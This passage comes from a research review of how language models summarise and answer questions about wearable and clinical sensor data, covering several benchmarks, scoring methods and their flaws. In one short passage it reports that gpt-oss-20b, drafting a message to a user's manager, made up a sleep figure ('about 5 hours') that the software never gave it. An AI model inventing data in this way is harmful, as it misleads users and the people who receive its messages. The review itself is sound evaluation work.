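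Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code on the same data raised its score from 51.2% to 71.3%. Most of the gain came from calculation questions, where its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%, while its score on interpretation questions rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. Its overall 71.3% with code was close to the 72.9% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without code.

PHIA had shown a similar benefit earlier. The model plans a calculation, writes the code, reads the result and decides what to do next, and can search the web. It answered 84% of the objective questions correctly, compared with 74% when the same model had one attempt at writing code and 22% when it worked from the numbers as text.

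The 22% figure is out of date. Kodathala and colleagues gave current models 120 of PHIA's questions. The models answered without code, from the record pasted into the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 matched PHIA's official answers on 57% of the questions and GPT-6.2 Astra on 54%.

Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the programs that calculate the benchmark's official answers. When a PHIA question asks about the "last 7 days", the official answer covers eight. Some questions about light sleep have answers calculated from total sleep. After Kodathala and colleagues rescored the questions using the stated number of days, Claude's accuracy rose to 67%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's improved by a similar amount.

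Writing code can also introduce new errors. Among PHIA's responses that used code, 19% included code that failed to run properly, compared with 40% when the model had only one attempt. Crashes are visible, but code that averages the wrong week can still run and give the model a plausible number without an error message.

### Ready-made calculations

Developers can reduce coding errors by having the model choose from tools that have already been tested. In WEQA, for example, a language model plans which tools to use, the tools analyse the data, and a final step checks the answer against the evidence. On questions about recent days, WEQA gave the exact answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a system that wrote its own code.

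The same model gave the exact answer at most 10.0% of the time when it received the data as text. This figure understates how well reading from text works, because Zhang and colleagues had reduced the data to hourly or daily values to fit it into the prompt, which may have made some exact answers impossible to recover. WEQA's accuracy depended little on the choice of language model. It was 95.6% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 97.2% with Qwen3-Max.

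AskWearables also raised accuracy, but about half of its 14-point gain on the synthetic questions may come from the design of the test. Some models used up their output limit on the pasted record without answering. The official answer to one question, about trends in heart rate variability, followed nearly the same rule as the software. Without those cases, the gain was 7 points.

Kodathala and colleagues also tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 152 questions about 16 real people. Four models improved by 12 to 21 points with AskWearables. The two strongest got worse, with gpt-oss-120b falling from 90% to 82% and gpt-oss-20b from 91% to 80%, partly because the software sometimes analysed a longer period than the question specified.

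After the researchers revised the planning instructions, average accuracy with AskWearables on these questions rose from 83% to 88%, and gpt-oss-120b reached 89%. The researchers had already seen the earlier results on the same questions, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

Fixed calculations can also leave the model without the answer. AskWearables did worse on PHIA's questions than pasting in the record did, partly because its privacy rules released as little data as possible. When a question asked how many days met some condition, the software counted the days but gave the model only a yes or no on whether there were any. This happened in 191 of 1,080 runs. In a narrative, the same design could turn "five nights under six hours" into "some short nights".

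### Correct calculations do not guarantee correct conclusions

On the synthetic questions, models using AskWearables gave 29 wrong answers in 900 runs. In 28 of the 29, the model had received a result from the software. Some models had queried the wrong dates, and others ignored a warning that days were missing. In four runs, the model received a list of nights that were all longer than six hours and still answered that the person had slept less than six hours on at least one of them.

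In a privacy test, Kodathala and colleagues asked models to write to a user's manager to move a meeting, using the user's sleep data as the reason. The software gave gpt-oss-20b only a general comparison with the user's normal sleep, but the model invented a number, writing that the user had slept "about 5 hours". This was the only such case the researchers counted in 300 runs with AskWearables. They were looking for a few specific types of private information, so the count does not estimate how often models invent findings.

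HEARTS shows a wider gap between calculating and drawing conclusions. All 16 models could run Python, and Li and colleagues compared them with a naive baseline of simple methods such as guessing. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Naive baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate statistics | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Find when an event happened | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Classify a bodily state, such as a sleep stage | 0.33 | 0.43 |
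| Infer a fact about the person, such as whether they have Parkinson's disease | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Analyse change over several visits | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the baseline. Its lead was larger on most tasks, but the baseline gets full marks for calculation, which narrows the overall gap. The model was still far behind specialised software. On the tasks with published results for such software, the software scored 0.85 for classifying bodily states and 0.86 for inferring facts about a person.

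The models did well when a task had a clear rule, such as a fixed threshold for low blood pressure. Without such a rule, they often used simple methods. When asked to fill in a missing stretch of signal, they typically drew a straight line across the gap or copied an earlier section and added noise. Extra signals often didn't help, because the models either ignored them or got distracted by them. A clinician therefore can't assume that a narrative based on five sensors is better supported than one based on a single sensor.

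WEQA addresses this weakness by passing difficult judgments to specialised prediction models. On tasks such as detecting COVID-19 from a cough or identifying stress or high blood pressure, it reached 83.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people with and without the condition. The system that wrote its own code reached 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test records were new to the prediction models but came from the same datasets as the training records, so accuracy could be lower in other populations. Even at this accuracy, most alarms for a rare condition would be false.

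### When the right answer is "unknown"

WearableQA cannot measure abstention, because a model has to choose one of ten options and gets no credit for declining to answer. When the researchers withheld the time series from Claude, the sensible response to most questions would have been to say that the data were missing, but the scoring would have counted that as an error.

AskWearables accepts "unknown" as an answer. Five of its 100 synthetic questions can't be answered reliably because days of data are missing. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon answered "unknown" to all five, with or without the software. Mistral Small 3.1 gave a definite answer to all five when it read the pasted record, but answered "unknown" to each of them when the software warned it about the gaps.

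The results on real data were worse. Eight of the 152 questions had "unknown" as the only correct answer, which made 48 runs across the six open-weight models. The models answered "unknown" in 12 of those runs with the pasted record and in only 3 with AskWearables, where they often repeated whatever value the software had returned. Kodathala and colleagues did not run the three leading models on these questions. Eight questions are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that precise-looking results can make a model less likely to answer "unknown".

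A high refusal rate can also be misleading. Kodathala and colleagues included 60 PHIA questions that their software does not support. Models using the software answered "unknown" in 84% of runs, compared with 48% when given the pasted record. But 26 of the 60 questions could be answered from the data, for example by calculating a median, so refusals on those questions reflected a limit of the software rather than missing evidence.

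### How far the scores apply to current models and free text

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those tested in WearableQA. Progress can be quick, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.6% on the benchmark and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%. The older models' scores are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, though they still apply to products that run on the older or smaller models.

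AskWearables offers some evidence on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra answered nearly all of its synthetic questions correctly from the pasted record. Gemini 4 Neon answered 82% correctly and reached its output limit before answering the other 18 questions.

The questions in AskWearables are much easier than those in WearableQA. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 72% on AskWearables and 29.3% on WearableQA. A near-perfect score on AskWearables therefore doesn't show that a model could identify a complicated trend in 500 days of real data.

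Benchmark scores are also hard to convert into error rates for narratives. GPT-5.4's score of 51.2% does not mean that half the sentences it writes about a person's data would be false. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers write the false statements and the model only selects one. When the model writes freely, it might avoid calculations it does poorly, or it might mention a mood or symptom that no question covered.

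Narratives also contain many statements, so small error rates add up. If each narrative contained ten statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct, only about 74% of narratives would be free of errors (0.97^10).

Question-and-answer tests also reveal little about omissions, because the question specifies what to look for. A model that correctly counts unusual episodes when asked might not mention them in a weekly summary. To measure omissions, researchers have to compare whole summaries with recorded events, as Shukla and colleagues did with home-monitoring data from people living with dementia.

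Most of these tests treat the device's record as the truth. If a watch fails to detect most of the time its wearer lies awake, a benchmark built on its data would still treat its figure for time awake as the correct answer.

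## Experiments that check generated summaries against recorded events

Event-based evaluation measures what a summary leaves out, which question-and-answer benchmarks largely miss. Software lists the notable events in the sensor data, such as an hour of fast heartbeat, and then checks whether the summary mentions each one.

Shukla and colleagues ran such an experiment in March 2026 on data from the TIHM project, which monitored people with dementia at home. *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, which covers 56 people and 2,803 patient-days. Participants used home devices to measure their blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, usually once a day. Motion and door sensors recorded movement around the home, and 17 people had a sleep-tracking mat under the mattress. Shukla and colleagues set aside 100 patient-days for the test and used the rest to develop their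 prompts.

### How the scoring works

The evaluation has four steps:

1. Software compares each vital sign with a fixed normal range. A value outside the range becomes an abnormality event, stored with its direction and size.
2. If values stay outside the range for at least 30 minutes, the software also records a duration event.
3. A language model writes a summary of the day.
4. The software searches the summary for each event. A mention counts only if the text names the right vital sign and explicitly describes it as abnormal, for example as "high blood pressure".

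Two formulas turn the matches into scores:

recall = events mentioned in the summary / events in the data

coverage = types of measurement mentioned / types of measurement recorded

Low recall means the summary omitted abnormal events. Coverage also counts normal results. If the devices recorded blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and sleep, and the summary mentioned only the first two, coverage would be 50%.

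### One patient-day

On 11 June 2019, one participant's readings included these systolic blood pressures (the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading):

| Time | Systolic pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 14:36 | 188 |
| 17:18 | 183 |
| 17:41 | 181 |
| 17:42 | 177 and 173 |
| 17:45 | 174 |
| 17:55 | 178 |

The normal range for systolic pressure is 90 to 140. The readings from 17:18 to 17:55 are all above 140, so the day has an abnormality event for high systolic pressure. These readings span 37 minutes, which also meets the rule for a duration event.

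The generated summary described the pressure as "abnormally high at 150 mmHg (peak value)" and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. Because it named the right vital sign and called it abnormal, the event counts as mentioned. If that were the day's only abnormality, recall would be 100%. But the recorded peak was 188 mmHg, and it came more than an hour after the stated episode ended. These errors do not lower recall. Shukla and colleagues present the case as a reason to check values and times as well as mentions.

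On another day, a participant had a systolic pressure of 177 and the model wrote that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". Recall for that event is zero, the same as if the summary had not mentioned blood pressure, although the false reassurance could be worse for a doctor than an omission.

### Clear summaries that left out abnormal events

The researchers gave models the data in three forms: readings as text, summary statistics, and plots. GPT-4o-mini rated each summary's clarity from 1 to 5, based on coherence, readability, and professional tone.

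| Input | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 46.4% | 3.27 |
| Text | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 41.4% | 4.00 |
| Text | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 1.70 |
| Text | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 15.6% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 99.3% | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 94.2% | 4.00 |
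| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 56.6% | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 15.6% | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 100% | 2.71 |

Llama 3 8B's summaries scored 4.00 for clarity both when they included none of the abnormal events and when they included a third of them, so a reader could not have detected the omissions from clarity alone.

Two automated measures of factual consistency, SummaC and AlignScore, were also poor guides to whether a summary included the recorded events. Both estimate how well a source supports a text. Gemini's summaries had the highest recall but scored 0.38 on SummaC and 0.16 on AlignScore, lower than the 0.57 and 0.31 for Llama 3 8B's summaries from text, which had zero recall. A summary can score well by making only safe statements, because neither measure checks for omissions.

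### Why the plots may not explain the best score

Shukla and colleagues conclude that plots help models notice events, but they gave plots only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the others, and did not test that model with text or statistics. In WearableQA, by contrast, plots lowered GPT-5.4's score.

The instructions also differed. The prompt for readings as text gave no normal ranges and asked for trends and "significant spikes/dips". The other two prompts listed the ranges and told the model to label values "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". The plot prompt also supplied a sentence to use, with the name of the vital sign followed by "was Abnormally High" and the value, which is almost exactly the wording the scoring software searches for. Gemini also received a separate plot for each vital sign, with the thresholds marked, which made full coverage easy.

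Some of the zeros for text may therefore reflect wording. "Systolic pressure reached 177 mmHg" is accurate and useful to a doctor, but it would count as an omission because it doesn't call the reading high. The false "within normal limits" statement shows that at least some of the omissions were real.

The gain from adding statistics is also hard to attribute to the statistics alone. Llama 3 8B's recall rose from 0% to 33.3%, but the model also received normal ranges and clearer instructions. Because abnormal values were flagged, the model no longer had to detect most abnormalities itself. It still left out two-thirds of the abnormalities, which better arithmetic alone would not fix.

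The number of events also appears to be small, since four of the recall figures match whole numbers out of 48 (1, 9, 13 and 16). If the total was about 48, Gemini's lead over Gemma 3 27B with statistics is about four events, which could be due to chance.

Duration recall is even less certain. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there may have been as few as five sustained events. That would fit the dataset, because a 30-minute rule rarely applies to measurements people take once a day. A model that normally catches 70% of sustained events would still find all five about one time in six, so Gemini's 100% is only weak evidence that it detects them reliably.

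A fairer test would give one model the same days in all three forms, with the same normal ranges and the same required wording.

### Invented events and fixed thresholds

The scoring method flags statements that match no recorded event, but neither the main results nor the appendix reports how often they occur. This is a serious gap because over-reporting can raise recall. A program that described every vital sign as both abnormally high and abnormally low, every day, would score 100% for abnormality recall. Shukla and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the main safety risk in such summaries, but without a rate of invented events, their results cannot show whether omissions or inventions are more common.

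The results also depend on where the researchers set the thresholds. The TIHM project used different limits when it decided which readings should alert its monitoring team:

| Measurement | Normal range in the benchmark | Range that raised no TIHM alert |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 90–140 | 80–190 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 60–90 | 50–110 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 50–90 | 55–100 |
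| Temperature (°C) | 35.0–37.5 | 35.0–37.6 |

The benchmark counts the systolic readings of 177 and 188 as abnormal, but neither would have raised a TIHM alert. A heart rate of 52 would have raised an alert, although the benchmark treats it as normal.

Fixed thresholds also give every abnormality the same weight. Omitting a systolic pressure of 142 lowers a summary's recall as much as omitting one of 188. A clinician would consider the patient's usual blood pressure, their medication and whether a second reading confirmed the first.

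Researchers could bring the test closer to clinical judgement by scoring summaries against the confirmed health events in the dataset. Palermo and colleagues report that the monitoring team contacted participants to find out whether they had experienced a health event, and that 49 people had at least one confirmed alert. Labels based on these alerts would still miss problems that never raised one.

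The prompts asked for an account of activity and sleep as well as vital signs, but the benchmark's events cover only vital signs, so errors about activity or sleep do not affect recall. Most of *TIHM*'s participants (41 of 56) lived with a partner, and *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, which used the same data, notes that the motion sensors cannot identify who is moving. A summary could therefore attribute a partner's trips to the kitchen to the patient without lowering its recall.

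### Why text-overlap scores miss a reversed trend

Many studies skip event checks and compare the generated text with a reference text. ROUGE-1, a common score, measures how many words the two have in common. Suppose that the first sentence below is the reference and a model writes the second:

- "Heart rate rose steadily over the past two weeks."
- "Heart rate fell steadily over the past two weeks."

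Eight of the nine words match, so the ROUGE-1 score is 0.89 out of 1, even though the model reversed the trend. A correct paraphrase, "Pulse has climbed gradually for a fortnight", shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

BERTScore is designed to allow for paraphrases. It uses a language model to represent each word as a vector that depends on its context, then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text. This helps it match "pulse" with "heart rate". But "rose" and "fell" occur in similar sentences and tend to have similar vectors, so a summary that reverses a trend can still score high when its other words match.

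*SensorLM* shows that a high BERTScore can be weak evidence that a model understands sensor data. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote captions for a day of watch data and scored 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the specially trained SensorLM model. But Gemini performed at about chance when asked to identify activities from the same kind of data. Its caption prompt included several examples, so it could have copied their style without understanding the data.

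### Captions from templates and from another model

Overlap scores also depend on the quality of the reference. *SensorLM*'s researchers produced theirs with software, using 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people. They created three kinds of caption:

- Statistical captions report the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal.
- Structural captions describe rises, falls and spikes that an algorithm finds in the signal.
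- Semantic captions list sleep, exercise and any moods that the person logged, with times.

The software inserts these details into sentence templates, so a statistical caption will match the device's record unless the code has a bug. A structural caption is as reliable as the algorithm that detects the trends. Semantic captions also depend on what people logged. "The person logged their mood as Frustrated at minute 1110" is faithful when the software copies it from a log. A model trained on such captions but given only sensor data has no log to copy, so the same sentence in its output would be invented.

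The researchers tested SensorLM's own captions on 200 examples and scored them with BERTScore, ROUGE and METEOR, a similar measure. They could have scored events directly, because the captions list activities with start and end times. In one example from the project's *SensorLM* poster, the generated caption and the reference matched on an elliptical session and almost exactly on a walk. For a third event, one listed spinning from minute 603 to 625 and the other an unspecified workout from minute 589 to 622. An event-based score would identify that disagreement separately instead of averaging it into an overall score, as overlap measures do.

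SensorLM did better on a matching task, where it picked the right caption for a day of data from about 40,000 options 96.1% of the time. This shows that it links text to the signal, but choosing a correct caption is easier than writing one.

Aiwei Zhang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to write the reference descriptions for *MotionTeller*. They averaged each person's movement by hour and asked GPT-4o to describe the 24 resulting numbers, then trained MotionTeller to produce the same descriptions from the minute-by-minute data. Because their hardware was limited, they used only 7,769 of the dataset's 54,383 pairs of movement data and descriptions, one day per person.

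An hourly average can hide a ten-minute walk, in which case GPT-4o's description would not mention it. If MotionTeller learned to report the walk, its overlap score against that description could fall.

Two of the MotionTeller researchers checked GPT-4o's reference descriptions for 30 people and gave them average scores of 28.3 and 28.6 out of 30. This is some evidence that the references were sound, but the sample was small and the raters worked on the project. MotionTeller's own summaries scored 0.72 on ROUGE-1 and 0.92 on BERTScore, which here measure how closely the summaries resemble GPT-4o's descriptions. The study reports no error rate against the movement data.

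The scores can miss problems in a summary, as one published example from MotionTeller shows. The researchers describe the person's activity as rising through the day to a modest peak in the evening. The generated summary says activity was steady in the afternoon and evening, then ends by saying it gradually increased from morning to evening. The researchers presented the summary as accurate, though they acknowledged that some of its phrases could apply to many other people.

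### Checking heart reports against the waveform

Researchers can check text about electrocardiograms (ECGs) more directly, because many ECG findings have numerical definitions. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and each heartbeat produces a standard sequence of waves. A "prolonged PR interval", for example, means that more than 200 milliseconds pass between the start of the first wave, the P wave, and the start of the next group, the QRS complex. Software can measure that interval to test whether the statement is correct.

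Some projects use such measurements to create training reports. For *MEETI* (2025), GPT-4o wrote detailed interpretations from beat-by-beat measurements and the existing report. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added rules from a cardiology textbook, so that the model writing the training reports had to apply fixed thresholds in a fixed order. *ECG-LENS* (2026), unrelated to the LENS project on mental health, instead has a language model refine existing reports into training references.

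ECG-R1 scored 80.6 for grounding its reports in ECG features, compared with 47.3 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 30.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. But DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned these scores and also wrote the reports used to train ECG-R1, so it may have given higher scores to reports in a style like its own. A second model also rescored the outputs.

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ECG-R1 and other models could support a diagnosis with evidence from the signal. Software measured the waves in more than 6,400 ECGs. For each finding behind a diagnosis, a model had to choose the right criterion, identify whether the finding was present, locate or measure it, and determine whether the evidence was sufficient.

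On one of the two datasets, ECG-R1 gave the right initial diagnosis 85.9% of the time but got every step in the chain right in only 6.4% of cases. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so in 6.8%. One mistake counted as failure, so even a model that was right at most steps would often fail.

The answer format also hurt ECG-R1's performance. Even when given all the correct evidence, ECG-R1 often answered "further findings are required". When the only options were "yes" and "no", its accuracy was about 90%. But the format is only part of the explanation, because ECG-R1 completed an average of only 1.8 of the four steps for each finding, so it usually failed before the final decision. A correct diagnosis in a report is therefore weak evidence that the measurements cited for it are correct.

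These tests use multiple-choice questions, but Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) developed a checker for free text in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*. The checker uses Claude Opus 4.5 to split a report into separate findings and write code that tests each one against the raw ECG. The researchers tested the checker on cardiologists' notes and on copies in which they had reversed findings, such as changing "ST elevation" to "ST depression".

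The checker confirmed every finding in 66.9% of the original notes and in 12.4% of the reversed ones. It can therefore detect many reversals that an overlap score would miss, but it makes too many errors to approve reports on its own. If half the notes in a batch were reversed, about 84% of the notes that passed would be originals. Physicians who reviewed the failures in a smaller set traced 63% of them to slight errors in measuring the waves, such as 121 milliseconds where the limit was 120. In some other cases, the code correctly contradicted the cardiologist's note.

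The ECG checker looks in the signal for evidence of what the text claims, so it can catch invented findings and misstated trends. The dementia-monitoring test catches omissions by checking whether the text mentions each event in the signal. A study of wearable summaries could run both checks on the same text and report both error rates. Neither check would work for a sentence such as "the wearer felt anxious", because no measurement defines anxiety the way the 200-millisecond threshold defines a prolonged PR interval.

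## Experiments that compare symptom narratives with patients' own reports

No sensor can confirm that a person felt anxious, so the experiments below compare the symptoms a language model infers from sensor data with the person's own answers. The most detailed is LENS, which Xu and colleagues released in December 2025. It used 50,957 self-reports from 258 people with major depression.

A narrative can agree with the patient without being faithful to the data. If a model guesses correctly that someone feels guilty, its statement is true, but no measurement supports it. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), a paper on health summaries written for patients, argues that faithfulness must be checked against the raw evidence rather than a reference text. LENS's automated scores all rely on reference texts.

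### Early studies asked for a diagnosis or a score

In *From Classification to Clinical Insights*, Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 tables containing 28 days of phone and wearable data for each student and asked whether the student was depressed. The correct answers came from the PHQ-4, a four-question screen for depression and anxiety scored from 0 to 12. The researchers made the task easier by leaving out borderline scores, from 1 to 5. The best accuracy was still only 61.1% on 90 records, or 55 correct answers, compared with about 45 expected from guessing.

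Some of the models' answers barely depended on the data. GPT-3.5 answered "No" every time. When the prompt included the official diagnostic criteria for depression, GPT-4 answered "Yes" for 99% of the records. When asked to rate severity, all three models always chose the middle of the scale.

The models also generated explanations of their reasoning, and 15 graders checked the numbers and trends in 480 of them. About a quarter of GPT-4's explanations contained at least one numerical error. Eight mental-health professionals who tried GPT-4 on the same kind of data didn't want it to diagnose patients. They preferred observations tied to specific dates, and questions they could raise with the patient.

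*Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models on ten tasks, such as predicting a stress rating or detecting a sleep disorder. The paper's own fine-tuned model, HealthAlpaca, did best on eight. Some prompts included the person's self-reported mood, so the stress predictions did not come from passive sensing alone. For the rating tasks, the paper also does not report the error from predicting the average rating for everyone. Without that baseline, a small error could mean that the model interpreted the data well or that most people gave similar ratings.

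### How ratings became reference narratives

LENS produced full narratives. Its participants wore a Garmin watch and used an Android app for 90 days. All had major depression, confirmed by a structured interview, and the researchers excluded people with bipolar disorder, psychosis or active suicidality. The group was 84% female and 93% college-educated, with an average age of 40. Participants completed an average of about 198 of a possible 270 self-reports.

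Software converted the ratings in each self-report into phrases:

| Rating | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0–25 | not at all |
| 26–50 | sometimes |
| 51–75 | often |
| 76–100 | constantly |

A patient who rated low mood at 25 out of 100 is described as having no low mood, while one who rated it at 26 is described as having it "sometimes".

The software placed each phrase in a template sentence and joined the sentences into a summary. The summary sounded mechanical, so a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrote it. Three smaller models then scored the rewrite from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and freedom from invented details. A rewrite passed if its total was above 20 out of 25 and the models' average confidence was above 0.8. Otherwise, Qwen rewrote the summary again. A rewrite with the worst possible score for invented details could still pass with a total of 21 if it scored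 5 on everything else.

This produced 50,957 summaries and 101,914 answers to questions about single symptoms. The whole process would have cost about $7.75 at commercial prices, so other groups could build similar datasets cheaply.

The reference narratives do not describe any sensor data. A typical training example pairs four hours of pulse, movement and phone use with a statement such as "the person often felt bad about themselves". Nothing in the example shows which measurements, if any, support the statement.

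### How LENS reads the data

The encoder in LENS, a small network that turns readings into vectors, receives seven streams for each four-hour window: heart rate, wrist movement, steps, Garmin's stress score, latitude, longitude, and whether the phone was unlocked. The previous night's sleep and the total conversation time, in seconds, go into the prompt as plain numbers.

The encoder first rescales each stream:

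rescaled reading = (reading − average) / standard deviation

It then cuts the stream into patches of eight readings and converts each patch into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same size as the vector the language model uses for a word. The seven streams contain 2,688 readings, which become 336 vectors. With the written instructions, a typical input takes about 930 tokens, compared with 3,679 for plots and more than 15,800 for the readings as text.

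Training had two stages. In the first, the encoder learned to represent general features such as trends and correlations, mostly from the question-and-answer data of an earlier system, ChatTS, plus a small share of symptom narratives and general questions. The second stage adjusted both the encoder and the language model. In this stage, 30% of the examples were answers about single symptoms, 30% were full summaries, and the rest taught the model to follow answer formats and handle series of different lengths.

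The researchers used data from 180 people for training, 38 for validation and 40 for the final test. Nobody appeared in more than one group, which avoids a possible flaw in many of the stress-detection studies that Sharma and colleagues reviewed.

### How the scoring works

Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared each generated narrative with its reference. For each of 14 symptom categories, it recorded whether the symptom was reported in each text and how severe it was, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Two scores were calculated from these records.

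The first is coverage, which measures whether the two texts report the same symptoms:

precision = symptoms in both texts / symptoms in the generated narrative

recall = symptoms in both texts / symptoms in the reference

coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Invented symptoms lower precision, and omitted ones lower recall. The paper lists all three formulas under "coverage" without saying which one it reports, but it most likely reports the last.

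The second score, presence alignment, also considers severity. Each symptom that appears in at least one text earns points:

| Comparison of the two texts | Points |
|---|---|
| Same severity | 1 |
| One level apart | 0.75 |
| Two levels apart | 0.25 |
| Three levels apart, or symptom in only one text | 0 |

presence alignment = total points / number of symptoms in at least one text

In this fictional example, the narrative reports an appetite problem that the patient did not have and misses the patient's anxiety:

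| Symptom | Patient's report | Narrative | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | often | often | 1 |
| Tiredness | constantly | sometimes | 0.25 |
| Appetite problem | not at all | often | 0 |
| Anxiety | sometimes | not mentioned | 0 |

Alignment is 1.25 / 4, or 0.31. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so coverage is 0.67. A statement with the wrong severity can still receive most of a point, so an alignment score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of a narrative's statements are correct.

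### Most of the gain came from training on patients' answers

The researchers compared LENS with two general models that had no training on the patients' data and were given only a few examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B received the data as text, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B received it as plots. The researchers also trained a text-only version of LENS without the encoder. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

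| System | Coverage | Presence alignment | ROUGE-L | Alignment on single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.801 or 0.753 | 0.601 | 0.410 | 0.732 |
| Text-only version, trained | 0.789 | 0.583 | 0.390 | not reported |
| Plots, untrained | 0.740 | 0.579 | 0.373 | 0.687 |
| Text, untrained | 0.614 | 0.372 | 0.151 | 0.665 |

The LENS paper reports coverage inconsistently. It gives 0.801 in the main results and the comparison of training-set sizes, but 0.753 in three other tables for what appears to be the same model. At 0.801, LENS is clearly ahead of the plot-reading model and narrowly ahead of the trained text-only version, but at 0.753 it is barely ahead of the plot-reading model and behind the text-only version.

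For summaries, training on the patients' answers raised alignment from 0.372 to 0.583 with the data still in text form. Adding the encoder raised it by only another 0.018, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is essential. The encoder made a much larger difference to wording on single questions, where ROUGE-L was 0.603 with it and 0.172 without. But the paper doesn't report an alignment score for the text-only version on those questions, so it is unclear how much of that difference reflects more accurate descriptions of severity.

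The lead over plots is also small, at 0.022. The published scores have no confidence intervals. The test included only 40 people, and each person's repeated self-reports are likely to resemble one another. Mental-health experts who rated a sample of narratives found no significant difference between the two systems.

### Giving LENS another patient's data

A model could learn how depressed patients usually answer and write much the same thing about everyone. To check for this, the researchers ran a sensor-shuffle test, in which they gave LENS other participants' sensor data and compared its narratives with the original patients' answers.

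| Score | Patient's own data | Another participant's data |
|---|---|---|
| Presence alignment | 0.601 | 0.480 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.410 | 0.408 |
| BERTScore | 0.776 | 0.775 |

Alignment fell by 0.121, or 20.1%. Xu and colleagues call this direct evidence that LENS grounds its clinical content in the sensor signals. They are right that the signals affect the output, because a model that ignored them would not have scored lower.

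In the same test, LENS kept about 80% of its alignment score when given someone else's measurements, so most of the score does not depend on having the right patient's data. Its wording also matched the references almost exactly as well as before. If a software fault attached the wrong person's data to a patient's file, a clinician could not tell from the style of the narrative.

LENS scored higher with the wrong person's data (0.480) than the untrained text model did with the right person's (0.372). On this measure, learning how patients in the study typically describe themselves helped more than having the correct readings.

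The test doesn't show which information in the signals LENS used. Swapping data between people replaces information about lasting traits, such as a person's usual heart rate or activity level, as well as about what happened in those four hours. LENS might detect that someone is generally inactive and predict more severe symptoms every time. That could raise its score without helping a clinician see whether the patient is getting better or worse. Swapping two windows from the same person would test this, but the researchers did not report doing so. They also don't say whether they swapped the sleep and conversation totals. If they didn't, the model still had some correct information about the patient.

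### A narrative that is the same for everyone

A harder test is whether LENS does better than a text that never changes. Suppose that every patient received this narrative:

"The patient often had little interest in activities, low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, appetite problems, feelings of failure and trouble concentrating."

The example narrative uses "often" for the first seven symptoms of the PHQ-9 and omits the last two, slowed or restless movement and thoughts of self-harm. Xu and colleagues did not test such a narrative. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, based on the frequencies they published for all 50,957 self-reports.

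For each of the seven symptoms, the fixed narrative earns 1 point when the patient also reported "often", 0.75 for "sometimes" or "constantly", and nothing for "not at all":

average points = share "often" + 0.75 × (share "sometimes" + share "constantly")

| Symptom | Sometimes | Often | Constantly | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 27.3% | 30.2% | 21.1% | 0.665 |
| Low mood | 26.3% | 29.6% | 20.3% | 0.646 |
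| Poor sleep | 21.4% | 27.2% | 23.5% | 0.609 |
| Tiredness | 17.4% | 35.5% | 35.9% | 0.755 |
| Appetite problems | 23.1% | 24.8% | 16.9% | 0.548 |
| Feelings of failure | 22.5% | 30.8% | 20.8% | 0.633 |
| Trouble concentrating | 22.5% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.668 |
| **Total** | | | | **4.52** |

The number of symptoms to divide by is at least seven, because the narrative always includes seven. The two omitted symptoms count only when the patient reported them, which happened in 43.8% of self-reports for movement and 8.8% for self-harm. The average is therefore 7 + 0.438 + 0.088, or about 7.53.

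presence alignment ≈ 4.52 / 7.53 ≈ 0.60

This is about the same as LENS's 0.601, even though the fixed narrative uses no sensor data. Its coverage would be about 0.83, higher than either figure published for LENS.

The comparison is only approximate, for several reasons:

- It covers nine of the 14 categories, because the paper gives no frequencies for the other five.
- The frequencies describe the whole group, and the 40 people in the test may have answered differently.
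- It divides one average by another, whereas the researchers scored each narrative separately. The effect of this should be small.
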